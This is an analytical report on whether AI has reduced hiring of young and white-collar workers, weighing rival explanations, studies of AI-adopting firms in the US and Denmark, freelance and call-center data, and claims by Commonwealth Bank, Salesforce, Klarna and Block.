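Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in more exposed occupations fared worse both in jobs that people can do remotely and in jobs that they can't. Offshoring is therefore unlikely to explain the entire gap, but this evidence is indirect. A direct test would require counting the jobs the same employers created abroad.

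Remote work could also hurt beginners without any job leaving the country. SIEPR points out that new employees learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, so employers have less reason to hire them. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, describes research that attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Unemployment for graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points of the 0.6-point increase.

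Remote work remains a credible partial cause, and the dispute over it stems partly from differences in data. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method as closely as possible to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. But they defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority score for the job. A 35-year-old starting a new career would count as junior by the seniority score but not by age.

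### Tariffs

Tariffs are the weakest of the rival explanations. They raise costs for manufacturers and importers, where most employees have jobs with little exposure to AI. The best argument for this explanation is that companies facing higher costs and uncertainty freeze office hiring first. RBC, a Canadian bank, lists rising input costs among the pressures on hiring, and Brookings names exposure to tariffs as a possible confounder, but neither tests the idea.

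The large US tariff increases came in 2025, too late to have caused a gap that was already visible in 2023 and 2024. Tariffs should also eliminate more jobs in factories and warehouses than in law firms. If so, they have reduced employment more in the group less exposed to AI, which would narrow the gap and lead researchers to underestimate AI's effect.

### A general fall in hiring

American employers have been hiring and dismissing few people. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) explains that this is hardest on the young because they depend on new vacancies, while people with jobs can stay where they are.

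A hiring freeze can seem to target young workers even if employers treat all ages alike. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. Employers stop hiring for a year but lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups lose their oldest members but gain as many from the group below. This undermines the use of older workers as a placebo, because they would show no decline whether the cause was AI or an ordinary freeze.

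The objection is strongest if exposed jobs depend more on new graduates. Someone who becomes a construction laborer at 18 automatically joins the 22-to-25 group four years later, but an accountant usually has to be hired into it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at exposed jobs that don't require a degree, and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar divergence in both. They also argue that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than the ordinary replenishment of that age group would imply. This is a good reply, although the figures for 18- to 21-year-olds come from a smaller sample and fluctuate more.

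If AI were replacing beginners in particular, we would also expect postings for junior jobs to fall faster than postings for senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the most exposed occupations, the two fell roughly in parallel and junior postings stabilized sooner. Frank and colleagues report that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found the same. A firm may advertise a junior job without filling it, but this is still some of the better evidence for a general slowdown.

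Young people in less exposed jobs have struggled too. The Economic Policy Institute found that unemployment rose over three years for young workers both with and without degrees, and took this as a sign that AI was probably not causing the weakness. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates of young adults at every level of education have grown more slowly than those of other workers. AI is a poor explanation for why young people whose work it can't do have struggled, but it could still explain why those in exposed jobs have done worse, because a fall in hiring that affects everyone equally doesn't create a gap between the two groups.

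*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate in the seven states of the bank's district to what it calls AI job demand.

### Education as a cause or a channel

Of the controls in the table, the share of workers with a degree reduces the estimate most, by half in one sample and by more than two-thirds in the other. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that made graduates less attractive to employers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could produce the same gap.

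It is hard to say whether controlling for degrees makes the estimate more accurate. AI is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that universities teach. If employers hire fewer graduates because AI supplies that knowledge, then the control removes part of AI's own effect. It is also difficult to compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control, about 9 and 18 points, as a range. Frank and colleagues interpret the drop from 18 to 9 as a sign of problems in the graduate job market generally. The payroll data aren't enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

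### Comparing countries

Another way to separate the causes is to look at places where one of them was absent, such as Europe, where firms did not face the US tax change. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) found that early-career employment fell after 2022 in both the United States and the European Union, and fell more in groups more exposed to AI. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

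These results make a purely American cause, such as Section 174, less likely. They are much weaker evidence against interest rates, because the European Central Bank also raised its rates sharply from 2022. Japan, which kept rates near zero until 2024, would be a more informative comparison.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics (2026), and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. CSLS's *The Weakest Link* attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring rather than job losses. Canada also had rapid population growth, which TD Economics argues added young jobseekers just as demand for them weakened. A general slowdown explains the Canadian figures at least as well as AI does.

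### Evidence from the whole economy

The Yale Budget Lab looks for disruption in the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each type of job. If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, that mix should change unusually fast. The lab's early 2026 report, quoted in Fortune (2026), found mostly "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". According to Brookings, the mix has changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* similarly reports no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

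Unemployment rates show the same pattern. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

This is strong evidence against mass displacement, but it provides little evidence about the young, who are too small a group to move the totals much. The occupational mix would not change if accounting firms hired fewer 22-year-olds and more 35-year-olds. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead also does not raise the unemployment rate for programmers.

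*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger estimate, from November 2026, by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the two groups' report lists AI as a possible cause.

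The estimate of 1.5 million lost jobs compares employment with a continuation of the old trend, so it includes any jobs lost to higher interest rates, remote work or offshoring as well as any lost to AI. The old trend came from years of unusually cheap borrowing. The jobs disappeared through reduced hiring, but this doesn't identify the cause, because a business slowdown and AI can both lead a manager to leave a post unfilled. The estimate does show that white-collar work has fared worse than other work, so a slowdown affecting all jobs equally can't fully explain the losses.

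### Why a surviving rival does not clear AI

A general fall in hiring, higher interest rates, remote work and changes in the market for graduates are all still plausible partial causes. Evidence that one of them contributed does not rule out AI, because a lost job can depend on two causes at once. For example, a bank may want to save money because interest rates have risen, and AI may let it do so by hiring fewer graduates.

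With all three controls in the table, the estimate for firms followed since 2018 is −8.0 points, with a margin of error running from about −19 to +3. This result isn't statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero, because the data are compatible with both a large effect of AI and none.

The other explanations are also strongest for 2022 and 2023, when few companies used AI seriously. Frank and colleagues' unemployment records end in October 2025, and their data on graduates' first jobs end in December 2024. If AI began to reduce hiring in 2024, as the same-firm comparison suggests, an earlier downturn and a later effect of AI could both be real.

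TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review by an advocacy group, sorted 28 widely cited publications into 13 that found or predicted significant displacement, 13 that considered it unclear and two that expected new jobs to make up for it. Many studies of AI's effect on jobs compare occupations by exposure over the same few years, so the same confounders could bias all of them, and more studies of this kind won't settle whether AI caused the losses. Frank and colleagues argue that separating AI's effect from other causes requires records of which firms actually adopted AI, linked to data on their workers.

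## Firms that adopted AI, and markets where its effect is easiest to see

Two research teams, one in the United States and one in Denmark, have built records of which firms have adopted AI. These records let researchers compare an accounting firm that has rebuilt its work around AI with one that has banned it, whereas an exposure score is the same for both. If using AI reduces the hiring of young accountants, their hiring should have fallen more at the firm that uses it. If it fell equally at both, a shared cause, such as higher interest rates, becomes more likely.

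The main weakness of such comparisons is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. AI will seem to create jobs if a company buys it because it is growing too fast to hire enough people, and to destroy jobs if the company buys it because it is losing money and would have cut staff anyway. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences here too, and check that adopters and non-adopters were following similar trends before the adopters began using AI.

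Better-paid workers in Denmark were more likely to take up AI chatbots, so a simple comparison can wrongly suggest that chatbots raised their pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used them nor been encouraged to. But the whole difference already existed before ChatGPT.

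### Junior jobs at American adopters

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) studies firms that adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The latest version, from May 2026, combines LinkedIn profiles with 198.8 million US job postings. Hosseini and Lichtinger searched the postings for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering", which left about 603,000. They then used a language model to pick out 131,845 postings for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build the technology into a firm's work. They count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such vacancy. By March 2025, 10,433 firms were adopters, which was 3.7% of the firms in the sample but about 16% of its employment.

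This method misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT without anyone being hired to set it up. Those firms end up in the comparison group, which should make the estimated effect too small. Still, the measure does seem to capture real differences in AI adoption. By late 2024, the share of workers' LinkedIn job descriptions that mentioned generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

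Junior employment followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effects of firm-wide changes, and again found a gap of about 9%. The decline was concentrated in the junior jobs most exposed to AI.

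Junior employment at adopters began to fall at the start of 2023, before most of the 10,433 firms had posted their first integrator vacancy. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first posted such a vacancy in 2025. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what managers expected AI to do, leading them to slow hiring in advance. If so, many of these losses were anticipatory cuts, but the data can't confirm it. Alternatively, the kind of firm that later adopts AI may have been heading for a slump in junior hiring anyway. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms on average, and more than half of them are in information or professional services.

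To separate these possibilities, the researchers aligned firms by the date of their first integrator vacancy. Relative to firms that had not adopted, junior employment was flat for two years before that date, started falling about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years. This is the study's best evidence that adoption itself matters. However, the data end in March 2025, so only firms that adopted by early 2023 can be followed for two full years, and only about 30 firms a month were adopting before 2023.

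They also tested whether adopters are simply more sensitive to interest rates. Between 2015 and 2021, junior employment at these firms responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy no differently than at other firms. This is evidence against the interest-rate explanation, but those years had no rate increases as large as those of 2022.

### Less hiring, without more departures

Nearly all of the decline came from reduced hiring. Junior separations, which include resignations and dismissals, also fell at adopters relative to other firms. An increase in layoffs is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a fall in resignations could hide one.

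Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, relative to non-adopters, and describe this as a drop of about 80%. That percentage is probably much too high for adopters. It comes from dividing 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average number of junior hires per quarter across all firms. Adopters hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so a loss of 4.0 is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

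Comparing numbers of hires instead of percentage changes causes another problem when the firms differ so much in size. Suppose a slowdown that has nothing to do with AI reduces junior hiring by 20% everywhere. A firm that used to hire 15 juniors hires 3 fewer, and one that used to hire 4 hires 0.8 fewer. The difference of 2.2 hires would look like an effect of AI. The 9% estimate for employment avoids this problem because it measures proportional changes, so it is the better figure to quote.

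The decline also amounts to a modest number of jobs. Juniors make up about 41% of staff at the average adopter, and adopters account for 16% of employment, so a 9% decline among their juniors comes to about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. This estimate assumes that AI caused the whole decline and had no effect at other firms.

### What Danish records rule out

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2024 to find out who had adopted AI. With Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, they invited 115,000 people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, customer support specialists, software developers and teachers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The researchers linked these answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024. The records also cover colleagues who weren't surveyed and people who had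 since left.

The main comparison is between workplaces that encourage employees to use chatbots, about 43% of the total, and those that don't. The firms' choices are less likely to distort this comparison than the one in the American study, because many otherwise similar employers made different decisions. Within an occupation, observable characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in who encourages chatbots.

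Early-career employment fell in several of these occupations, much as it did in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. Total hours, hiring and job losses didn't differ either, even where employers had also bought a company chatbot and trained staff to use it.

A finding of no effect is stronger evidence when its margin of error is smaller. If a study estimates an effect of zero, give or take 15 percentage points, AI could still be eliminating one job in eight, so the result doesn't show that the effect is small. If the margin is 2 percentage points, the study has ruled out any larger effect. Economists call this a precise null, and it is evidence that any effect is small.

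The Danish result is a precise null. It rules out an effect of more than 2% on total hours at workplaces that encourage chatbots, and of more than a third of a percentage point on the share of their staff who are early in their careers. Humlum and Vestergaard use the second limit to work out how much of the overall decline adoption could explain. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had suffered the largest fall that the data allow, the effect across all workplaces would be:

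0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The early-career share fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024, so adoption explains less than a quarter of the fall. This can be roughly compared with the American result. Early-career workers were about 8% of staff in these occupations, so losing 9% of them would reduce their share by about 0.7 points, twice the largest effect of adoption consistent with the Danish data.

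The method also detected some changes, so it was probably not too weak to find an effect. By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and those who moved tended to go into better-paid work.

### What a comparison of adopters can miss

The Danish null result is precise only for what the researchers measured. Their estimates for single occupations are much less certain and can't rule out a sizable effect on, for example, young software developers. The records end in December 2024, and encouraging people to use a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganizing a department around AI agents.

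A comparison of adopters with non-adopters also can't detect an effect that is the same for both. Suppose every law firm in Denmark stopped hiring graduates because its partners expected AI to do the work soon. Firms that used chatbots and firms that didn't would show the same decline, and the estimated effect would be zero even though AI had caused the whole decline. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. That is good evidence about pay but much weaker evidence about hiring, because people who never got a job weren't among the workers asked. Humlum and Vestergaard themselves list hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible reason for the decline among young workers.

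Like the comparisons between occupations, the American gap could understate or overstate the total number of junior jobs lost, depending on what happened at the other firms.

The two studies may also disagree because they measure different degrees of adoption. Fewer than 4% of the American firms had advertised for someone to integrate AI, whereas 43% of Danish workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Perhaps AI reduces junior hiring only at the firms that adopt it most extensively. The Danish study is the stronger evidence about the effects of ordinary chatbot adoption through 2024. The American study is more relevant to firms that are seriously reorganizing around AI, but other differences between those firms and the rest may still explain part of its result.

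Other adopters have grown. SIEPR describes a June 2026 study by Ramp, an expense management company, in which employment rose by 10% in the two years after firms bought AI for business use. The firms that spent most on AI per employee drove the increase. The choice to adopt matters most here, because companies with money to spend on AI were often already about to expand. Ramp's customers are also disproportionately technology firms. SIEPR also cites a Federal Reserve note that found no sign that adopting AI reduced firms' job postings, and Census Bureau data in which only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with gains as common as losses.

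Brookings warns that firms using AI today are still early adopters, so findings about them may not apply to later adopters. A company that adopts AI out of enthusiasm for new products may use it quite differently from one that adopts it years later because its competitors have lower costs.

### Freelance work after ChatGPT and image generators

Online freelance platforms have fewer of these problems. Clients buy one piece of work at a time, such as a product description or a logo, and can stop buying without giving notice or paying severance. The platform records each job. All clients gained access to ChatGPT on the same day, so the comparison doesn't depend on which firms chose to adopt it or when. If orders fall mainly for writing, a writing tool is a more likely cause than a general business slowdown, which should reduce orders for many kinds of freelance work.

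In a 2024 study of Upwork, a large freelance platform, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT could affect, such as copyediting, with those in less affected ones. In the months after ChatGPT's release, affected freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Freelancers who sold design and images also lost work and income after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. A record of high-quality work didn't protect people, and the best freelancers may even have lost more. In salaried employment, by contrast, the losses are concentrated among beginners.

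In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted clients' job posts instead. They found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

The 21% fall is in the amount of work clients advertised and the 2% fall is in the number of jobs each freelancer got, so the two figures are less contradictory than they look. If some freelancers leave a platform, those who stay can keep nearly as many jobs each while the total falls much further. Clients may also have cut back most on posts that would never have led to a contract.

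These results cover the first months of tools that could write a short article or a piece of code but couldn't manage a whole project. AI can now do much longer tasks, so the early percentages are a poor guide to how much freelance work it removes today. They are still some of the clearest evidence that AI can remove paid work, because the losses came soon after each tool's release and in the kind of work the tool could do.

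### Call centers

Call center work is mostly salaried, but many companies buy customer support from outside contractors and, as with freelancers, can reduce or end those contracts fairly quickly.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

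Comparing call centers with other white-collar work in middle-income countries gives better evidence of AI's role than the timing does. Before ChatGPT, call center employment there grew in step with other office and administrative work. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slowdown in those countries is a poor explanation. But the comparison can't separate AI's effect from other possible causes specific to call centers, such as customers using apps and websites instead of phoning.

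The most recent quarter shows the steepest drop, but it may be the least reliable. The call center data come from Revelio Labs, which also supplied the LinkedIn data for the American adoption study. For that study, Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded job histories again nearly a year later because people are slow to update their profiles. If the call center data are also missing recent hires, employment could look lower than it is.

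Many workers who leave call centers don't become unemployed, but they often earn less. Half of those who move take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher.

### Why Philippine call centers are still growing

The Philippines is one of the largest suppliers of outsourced customer support, and its industry reports growth. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that contact centers and related business services there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) described overseas call center employment as "still skyrocketing" in August.

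The global decline and the Philippine growth can both be real. If companies in rich countries close call centers at home and move part of the work to Manila, employment falls worldwide and rises in the Philippines. AI may help the Philippines win that work. The Straits Times cites a study in which an AI assistant helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the less experienced. Higher productivity could make the service cheaper and attract new clients, or it could mean that fewer people are needed to serve the same clients.

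Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports that the industry's own association credits AI for the growth. But employment might have grown by 60,000 or more without AI.

Growth appears to be slowing. In July 2026 the wider outsourcing industry cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). The low end is below the 1.9 million people the industry employed in 2025. AI may be part of the reason, but the old target was also very optimistic. The Straits Times calculates that reaching it would have required growth of about 9.6% a year, compared with 3.7% in 2025.

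Ammachchi also points out that revenue is growing faster than employment, as we would expect if AI let each worker handle more. But by his figures, the gap between the two growth rates narrowed while AI was spreading, from 1 percentage point in 2023 to 0.6 points in 2025. The industry forecasts a gap of 1.7 points for 2026, which would fit the AI explanation better if it proves correct.

Some job losses may not appear in the Philippine figures. Employers there can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, suspending their work without formally dismissing them. The outsourcing company TTEC allegedly did this to at least 1,500 people. Former employees said they had lost their jobs because Verizon, an American telecommunications company, had ended its contract. If a client ended a contract like this because of AI, the contractor and its workers might not know. The client could instead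 have found a cheaper supplier or moved the work back to its own country. US lawmakers and regulators have proposed measures to discourage offshore call centers, and even the prospect of new rules could make clients postpone expansion.

### How far this applies to salaried jobs

Freelance markets react quickly because the client is buying a task. An employer who pays a salary is buying someone's time, and can use it for something else when AI takes over part of the work. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. Severance pay and the cost of recruiting again also discourage employers from cutting staff as soon as a tool improves. We therefore expect AI to affect salaried work later than freelance work, and to affect hiring before layoffs.

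The 21% fall in freelance posts is therefore a poor forecast for salaried writers and programmers. The best guide to whether a job will see a similar fall is probably how closely it resembles a series of separate orders. Call center work is fairly similar, since each call is a separate task and managers can measure how many fewer people they need to answer calls. A teacher's or lawyer's job is much less similar, even if AI can do many of the individual tasks.

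Freelancers can lose work because salaried staff are doing more. If a marketing department stops ordering articles from freelancers because its employees now write them with ChatGPT, the freelancers lose income while the company's payroll stays the same.

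## Checking a single company's claim

Studies of thousands of firms can estimate AI's average effect on jobs, but they can't show whether AI caused the layoffs at a particular company. To judge that, an outsider has to look at what the company's software could do, who does the work now and how the business was doing before the layoffs. This rarely proves what would have happened without AI, but it can rule out some explanations.

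A claim has to be fairly specific for anyone to check it. A statement that AI is transforming the company is too vague. Jason Schloetzer, an associate professor at Georgetown's business school, told Quartz that a chief executive could say, for example, that of 500 eliminated positions, about 150 were cut because particular back-office functions were automated, and the other 350 because of market conditions and a change of strategy. An outsider could then ask which functions were automated and whether software now performs them.

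### Seven questions to ask

| Question | What the answer can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Did a working system exist before the cut? | If not, AI had not yet taken over the work | Managers may have cut in anticipation, or to pay for AI |
| Did it do the tasks of the people who left? | A coding tool is a poor explanation for dismissing recruiters | Staff who save time with AI may take on other people's tasks |
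| Did their workload fall? | Overtime and growing queues suggest that the firm still needed them | Workload also falls when a business loses customers |
| Who does the work now? | If colleagues or contractors do all of it, software has not replaced anyone | Colleagues may cope only because AI helps them |
| Did the firm advertise the posts again or move them abroad? | If so, it still needs people for the work | The new posts may be fewer, or AI may have made the move easier |
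| What had happened to headcount and profits beforehand? | Rapid hiring or falling profits suggest another motive | A second motive doesn't rule out AI |
| What did the firm tell other audiences? | A direct contradiction means that at least one account is wrong | Different accounts may each be part of the truth |

The quickest way to test a claim that AI has replaced people is to ask whether the company has a working system that does their jobs. Scott Dylan, who founded an AI investment fund, told Quartz that according to Forrester's research, many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature application ready to fill the roles. The Irish Times interviewed a former Oracle employee whose job was one of 21,000 that the software company cut in 2026 because of its increased investment in AI. She said that managers had pressured staff to use AI and were using them to train something that would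 ultimately replace them. If she is right, the replacement was still in training while she worked there and may not have been ready when she left.

It helps to compare the hours of work the software took over with the number of jobs lost. Software that takes over 1,000 hours of work a week replaces about 26 people working 38 hours each, so it can't by itself explain the loss of 100 jobs.

Past hiring matters because a company that hired too many people can lay off the excess and maintain its output without AI. Steady output after a layoff therefore doesn't show that AI made the cuts possible.

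Most of the information about a company's claim comes from the company, which decides what to publish. Evidence deserves more weight when it comes from a source with different interests, such as a union, or when the company would probably have preferred to keep it private.

The evidence may support a company's claim, support only part of it, contradict it, or be insufficient to settle it. The verdict can also differ between the narrow claim that AI took over the work and the broad claim that AI led to the job cut in some way.

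### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new "voice bot", an AI system that answers phone calls. A spokesman said the bank's technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025). According to the union's account in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

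Staff reported the opposite. *WIN*, a Finance Sector Union notice to members, described rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders having to answer calls. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not allow scrutiny of its call figures.

On August 21 the bank backed down. It told Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant after all. It apologized to the 45 employees, who could stay in their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout. The union said managers had admitted that they failed to allow for an increase in calls that would last several months.

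The bank did not say that the bot had failed. Total calls can rise even while a bot takes 2,000 a week, because they would have risen further without it. But even if the total had been steady, 2,000 calls would have been a weak reason to cut 45 jobs, since that is only about 44 calls per employee per week, or nine a day. Each call would have had to last more than 50 minutes to fill a 38-hour week, and the bank had described the bot as handling simple queries.

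The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact center positions, so an ordinary rise in demand could outweigh the bot's effect. The evidence contradicts the claim that AI had made these 45 people unnecessary. The union had an interest in disputing that claim, but the bank itself confirmed that it still needed the roles. Even so, the bot may have saved the bank some overtime or future hiring.

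### Salesforce's support staff

Salesforce, which sells business software, made a much larger claim about the same kind of work. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had reduced the support staff from about 9,000 people to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many customer conversations. The agents were Salesforce's own product, Agentforce. The company said fewer support cases were reaching its staff, it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and it had moved hundreds of people to other departments, so not all of the roughly 4,000 lost posts were dismissals.

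This account does well on the first three questions. The system was in use, it did the kind of work the support staff had done, and the company says their workload fell. Kate Leggett, the Forrester analyst, also found the account credible. But she told The Irish Times that boards increasingly order managers to automate "vast swathes" of these jobs because they regard customer service as a cost. A board that already wants to shrink a department may do so before the software is ready.

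The main weakness is that the figures come from Salesforce, which sells Agentforce and has a commercial interest in customers believing it replaced 4,000 people. An outsider would want to know how many cases the staff handled before and after, how many conversations the AI passed to a person, and whether contractors took over any of the work. Without those numbers, the claim is only partly supported. AI very probably reduced the number of support staff Salesforce needed, but nobody outside the company can say whether the reduction was 4,000 or half that.

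### Klarna's 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, published more detail. On February 27, 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month (Klarna, 2024). That was two-thirds of its customer service chats and, Klarna said, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11.

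The figure of 700 is Klarna's own estimate, but it is consistent with the rest of the announcement. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work about 6.7 million minutes, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. Chats used to take 11 minutes from start to finish, so three minutes of an agent's time per chat is a modest estimate, even if agents handled several chats at once and the assistant got the easier ones.

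Klarna's accounts also give the claim some support. Customer service and operations costs fell 14% in the first nine months of 2024 while revenue rose 23%, according to Wayt, in *Klarna’s AI Savings*. For the full year, those costs fell by $37 million, close to the $40 million improvement in profit that Klarna had predicted from the assistant. But Fintech Takes, a newsletter about financial technology, pointed out that they had fallen by even more the year before:

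| Year | Customer service and operations costs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023, before the assistant | $240 million | −$47 million |
| 2024, after its launch | $203 million | −$37 million |

Klarna had other reasons to save money. Its valuation had fallen from $45.6 billion to $6.7 billion in 2022, and it had responded partly by outsourcing more work, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). We can't tell from the accounts whether those savings would have continued in 2024 without the assistant.

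In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, seemed to take the claim back. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers again. By September he was telling Reuters that the company "probably over indexed a little bit" on using AI to save money (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

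The facts don't fit very well with the popular use of this case as an example of AI failing to replace people. The new recruitment drive started with two agents, and its long-term aim was to replace the few thousand human agents Klarna already used through outside contractors, not to take chats back from the AI. Siemiatkowski admitted a problem with quality, but the assistant could still have been doing a great deal of work. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that he clarified his comments within two weeks.

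Klarna disputes even that there was a problem with quality. It reported no drop in customer satisfaction after the launch. Leggett told Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle more complicated questions. Both accounts could be true. If most questions are simple and the assistant answers them quickly, average satisfaction can hold steady while the minority of customers with difficult problems get worse service.

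In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet Klarna's customer service and operations costs had risen 19% in the third quarter from a year earlier, from $42 million to $50 million. His claim could still be true, because the saving is relative to what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, and revenue had grown by 26%. But an outsider can't confirm the $60 million from the accounts.

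The claim that AI does the work of several hundred Klarna agents is well supported. The system existed, it did the relevant tasks, the numbers are consistent, and Klarna kept relying on it after admitting that the company had gone too far. Leggett suspects that Klarna emphasized the savings to look good before it listed its shares in September 2025. That is a good reason to distrust the precise figure of 853, but it hardly suggests that the assistant does little.

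It is less clear that AI explains why Klarna's own workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 by 2024 and about 3,000 by May 2025. Many of the agents worked for contractors, so any jobs they lost would not appear in those figures. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year, and about 20% of its employees leave annually. At that rate, a company of 5,000 that replaces nobody has 4,000 people after one year and 3,200 after two. AI may have allowed Klarna to leave the posts empty. Fortune (2026) reported that Siemiatkowski gave this reason on a podcast for expecting fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs. But a company short of money might have frozen hiring anyway, so this second claim is only partly supported.

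### Block's smaller team

Claims about support work are relatively easy to check because companies count chats and calls, but Block's claim covered a whole company. When Jack Dorsey cut about 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs in February 2026, he said that far fewer people could do more work, and do it better, with "the tools we're building", The Irish Times reported.

His wording leaves the first two questions open. Block was still building the tools, so they may not have been ready to do the work of 4,000 people, and he didn't say which tasks the tools had taken over. The tasks matter because a tool that doubles an engineer's output may do nothing for a compliance officer or a recruiter.

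Overhiring is another possible explanation for Block's layoffs. The company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and nearly 13,000 at the end of 2023. Even after the February cut, it had about 6,000, roughly 50% more than before the pandemic. A company that more than triples its staff in four years may well have hired people it didn't need, and it could lay them off without using AI to do their work.

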